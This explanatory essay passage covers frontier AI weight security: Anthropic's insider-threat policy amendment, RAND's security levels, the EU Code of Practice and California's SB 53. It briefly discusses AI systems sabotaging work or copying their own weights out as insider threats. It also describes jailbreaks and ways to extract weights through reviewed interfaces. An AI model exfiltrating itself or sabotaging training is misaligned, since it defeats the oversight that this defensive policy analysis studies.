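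Anthropic argued in the policy's change log that the standard addressed two dangers, neither of which depended much on theft by employees. The first was that many people with basic technical training might use a model to make weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to use a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than stolen weights, and that the relatively small number of employees capable of theft didn't significantly change the risk. The second danger was that an AI system might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

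Critics objected to the timing and substance of the amendment, which came about a week before Anthropic announced that the standard was in force. They pointed out that the company hadn't said what share of its staff the exclusion covered. Criminal groups were still in scope, and they commonly break in by taking over an employee's account. A model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread to people who wanted to build weapons. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the original standard, though they acknowledged it might have complied in ways it hadn't made public.

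The point about stolen accounts is a good one, but the amended standard still offered some protection, because an outsider with one employee's login would have to get past the security key and the second approver. The exclusion matters more when the employee is dishonest, because a trusted colleague can write a convincing justification and knows which approvers ask few questions. The suspicion about timing is harder to assess without the company's internal security reviews.

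A second dispute concerned Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run Anthropic's models. Anthropic's policy was to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that such a team at one of these companies could probably extract the weights if it had an executive's support and physical access to the machines. He didn't consider Anthropic's use of these data centers especially reckless, but thought it contradicted the policy as written.

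Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the standard to its cloud deployments without exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment addressed the concern. Another staff member took a similar view, reading "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access. Habryka objected that almost nobody outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that this definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had expected 50 to 100.

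The staff member doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access. He later said he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorized access to weights, and wasn't sure why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". A data center technician may have physical access to such a system without permission to read anything on it. Another participant argued that well-designed cloud hardware keeps even the provider's own staff away from customers' data, while Habryka doubted that it could withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access. In either case, the policy's wording was too vague for outsiders to tell whom the promise covered.

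Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the existing protections as a minimum, although their details may change. For more capable models, it no longer lists specific controls, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid, and instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low.

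For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research, the new policy recommends much more protection against insiders than the 2025 standard offered. Even malicious employees with the highest level of access should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the limits should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems.

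The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of the company's regular reports on its protections. A few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company in April. Nobody took any weights. Two-party control over the weight files wouldn't have prevented the incident, because using the models didn't require access to those files.

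The recommendation about chief executives is also difficult to meet with two-party control alone. An executive who can't approve their own request may still be able to pressure an employee into approving it, or tell an engineer to turn off the approval system. The example lab could bar approvers from deciding requests from anyone they report to, and require a board member's agreement to turn the system off.

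## What RAND's security levels and the law require of weight access

Anthropic could narrow its promise about insiders because AI companies mostly write their own rules for access to weights. Outsiders can compare those rules with RAND's five security levels, which have no legal force. European and California laws also cover weight security, but in much less detail.

### From 38 attacks to five levels

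In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Eleven of these methods involve stolen credentials, flaws in the access control system or ways around it, such as finding a less secure copy of the weights. Permission rules do little against many of the others, which include hidden flaws in suppliers' software and armed break-ins.

Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each group of attackers. A defense against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks seem infeasible for the three weakest groups, so defenses against them appear only at the top two levels.

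Each level includes everything below it. The table lists only the measures that concern access.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Access measures it adds | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A few predefined roles; a log of who opened the weights | Role-based access control |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; control of stray copies; hardware security keys; access only through the internal network; frequent removal of unneeded permissions | Roles plus attribute rules |
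| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A few central storage locations; no direct read access; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people; no permanent access; several approvers for each full copy, including a senior executive | Expiring grants, restricted interfaces and multi-party authorization |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on output; a wait of about a day before changes to interface code | Information-flow control enforced in hardware |
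| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that can't output the weights; nobody works alone | Mandatory isolation and multi-party control for everyone |

SL3 would change the example lab the most. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, so the interpretability researcher could still read every file on a server. At SL3 she would have to use functions that the security team has reviewed, run her own code with a cap on its output, or work in a room with no outside connection.

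Reviewed functions can leak more than they seem to. RAND warns that an engineer could repeatedly call a function that returns a single weight until they had every weight. An engineer could also extract the weights through a function that lets them choose any measure of the model's error.

For researchers who run their own code, RAND suggests keeping total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. It also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each of, say, 50 accounts. At the example lab, a 4-bit copy of the frontier checkpoint is 500 GB. The first limit would allow 5 GB of output a year across all researchers, but the quotas would allow 600 GB, more than the whole copy. An attacker with one account would need almost 42 years to extract the copy, so the quotas protect the weights only if the attacker controls few of the accounts.

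SL4 limits the total data sent over all outgoing connections to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent a year. For the 4-bit copy, that is about 6 kbit/s, or 200 tokens a second, which is one token a second for each of the lab's researchers. A site that served 10,000 tokens a second to the public would send 50 times the limit. RAND says the threshold needs more research. Some of its experts considered output limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

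The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, and the later SL5 draft is an attempt to make it achievable.

### Why ideas are harder to confine

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a competitor who stole two years of a lab's methods could match its results with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

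A lab can gather its weights on a few servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain these methods. The experts they consulted rated human spying and other threats outside computer networks as highly feasible for every group of attackers, including the weakest.

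This limits what removing someone's role can achieve. When Ines leaves project A, the lab can stop her from opening its new checkpoints, but she still knows how the project trained the old ones. Expiry dates protect ideas less than files, so the decision to admit someone to a project matters more. After five moves, Ines would know the methods of six of the lab's 20 projects, although her current role would show only one. The lab needs a permanent record of each project's past and present members to find out who could have leaked a method.

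Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their five security levels. From the second level up, each level sets tighter limits on how many places hold an idea and how many people know all of it. The example lab could divide a training method into four parts, each known to ten people, and let only three leads know the whole method. An attacker who took over one ordinary researcher's account would then get one of the four parts.

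Roles for these compartments would have to follow topics as well as projects, and the code repository and search tools would have to enforce the same boundaries. A lab that keeps most of its code in one repository, as OpenAI reportedly did, can't enforce them with document permissions alone. Compartments also hinder research, because someone who knows only the data recipe may not notice that it works badly with the optimizer settings.

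The first two levels for ideas are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal data classification, separate network segments and a program against insider threats. The top two may require isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to hurt productivity more than the equivalent rules for weights. They accept that a lab might choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. Protecting ideas more strictly than weights would make little sense, since people with access to the weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

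### The EU code on unreleased weights

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to manage systemic risks. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in some other way.

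The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

The code's text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Each company defines a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. The code then lists objectives, each with a default measure. For access to unreleased weights, the main defaults are:

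- a secure registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- access only for "required software and persons", with a check at least every six months
- security reviews of software that can reach the weights, and protections such as output limits
- a limit on how many people can reach the weights without those protections

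The code doesn't set a number for the last item, so the example lab could cut the group from 200 people to 150 and say it had complied. The six-month check is also slow. If the lab relied only on that check, someone who changed projects at a random moment would keep their old access for three months on average, compared with 15 days under 30-day grants.

The Future of Life Institute's text of the code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could reasonably obtain access to the weights or to "systems that manage the access". Under attribute-based rules, these checks could cover every project lead who can edit the project registry. The code also treats a model that copies itself out or sabotages training as an insider threat, and calls for sandboxes to contain it.

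Models less capable than one that anybody can download are exempt. This probably exempts the example lab's tier 1 models and some of its tier 2 models, and it will exempt more as openly available models improve. The company must protect the weights of its other models until it publishes or securely deletes them. A lab therefore needs the registry for deletion requests too, since it can't show that a checkpoint is gone unless it knows where every copy was.

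The export request is the most awkward to handle. The code usually requires independent evaluators to test a model, and their access may include the model's internal values and gradients. But RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from the weights and keeps every copy inside the lab's access control system. A lab can meet both requirements by letting evaluators work through a reviewed interface. RAND intended the gradient interface only for trusted researchers, though, so the lab would have to vet the evaluators about as carefully as it vets its own staff.

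The code's third draft seems to have been more demanding than the final version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it based an older version of its template for company safety policies on that draft (METR, 2025). That version called for "at least RAND SL3 security goals". The August 2025 version (METR, 2025), written after the final code, instead calls for measures designed to protect against "threat actors". The final code mentions RAND's study only as an example of guidance to which companies can compare their measures.

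### California's disclosure duty

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says developers must update the framework at least once a year.

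"Transfer" covers moving and exporting the checkpoint, and "modification" would cover tampering with it. The phrase doesn't mention reading the weights, although anyone who can read them all can copy them. It also doesn't set a minimum standard, so a developer could describe a few broad roles and an access log, which would correspond roughly to SL1.

*California SB 53* (2025) states the Legislature's intent "to create more transparency" and says safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for noncompliance, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

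AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's SB 53 didn't cover the hack involving OpenAI's models, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. The proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

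### What outsiders can check

| | RAND's SL3 | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism or outcome | Named mechanisms, some with numbers | Objectives with default measures; companies may substitute others | Neither; companies describe their own practices |
| Outside verification | Expert testers with access to code and employee logins, but no regulator | Reports to the EU's AI Office | A public framework; penalties through the attorney general |
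| Staff | Caps on numbers; screening every six months | Background checks and regular access reviews | "Internal parties" |
| Contractors | Suppliers with access need equally strong security | Named in the rule on background checks | Not named separately |
| Cloud providers | Dedicated machines and networks | Not named, but the registry covers all locations | Not named separately |
| AI agents | Only through limits on software that reaches the weights | Named as possible insiders | Only through a separate duty to manage risks from internal use |

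The EU's AI Office gets the most information of any outside body. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the code, a company must send the office a report before releasing a model, describing its security goal, every security measure and the reasons for any substitute measures. The report must also include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. But the code calls for such reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a company is unlikely to judge its own expertise inadequate.

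Assessing these reports takes expertise. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies and urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The Office can also request information and access to models, but a description of access rules may look sound even if half the permissions granted under them are out of date.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as relying on companies to design their practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say. The public can compare companies' frameworks, but the frameworks don't show who has recently accessed the weights.

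No AI company appears to have published an independent audit of access to its weights. The closest substitutes compare documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches companies' public statements to each measure in the code's third draft. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' security measures with the final code's commitments. These comparisons can reveal that a company hasn't made a commitment, but they don't test whether it keeps the ones it has made.

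An audit of the example lab could be simple. The auditor could scan storage for checkpoints missing from the registry, try to open a file using the account of someone who had left the project, and check a random sample of grants. If 5 percent of grants were out of date, a sample of 20 would have a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 a 95 percent chance. The lab could publish the error rate without revealing anything useful to a thief.

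### Named controls or outcomes

Naming specific controls lets auditors check them. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether more than 50 people have direct access to the weights. Showing that a system would stop a criminal group is much harder. A lab whose defenses would fail against one serious attack in ten would still have a 59 percent chance of passing five independent test attacks. RAND also warns that companies can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure.

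The opposing concern is that named controls go out of date, or draw attention away from a company's own weaknesses. RAND's cap of 50 people is already an example, since a lab could respect it while those people ran 10,000 AI agents with the same access. Limits on data transfer can also go out of date. For isolated networks at SL5, RAND allows up to 50 GB to leave each month after several people have reviewed it. At that rate, a 4-bit copy of the frontier checkpoint would take ten months to remove. If researchers fitted the same abilities into a model a tenth of the size, it would take one month.

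GovAI describes a similar dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. A rule that requires an outcome, such as "protect the weights from insiders", extends to AI agents without an amendment, but it also lets a company decide which insiders count. The EU code requires a security goal to include insider threats but doesn't specify how capable those insiders might be. Anthropic signed the code, and its 2025 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders.

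The code sets an objective and a default measure for meeting it, and lets companies use a different measure if they justify it. This seems better than setting only an objective or only a fixed measure, because companies can adopt new methods but have to explain them. Its weakness is that many of the default measures include no numbers. Regulators could require companies to report how many people and agents have direct access to the weights, how many full copies exist and how old the oldest unreviewed access grant is. Regulators could collect these figures without prescribing an access control system, and an auditor could check all of them.
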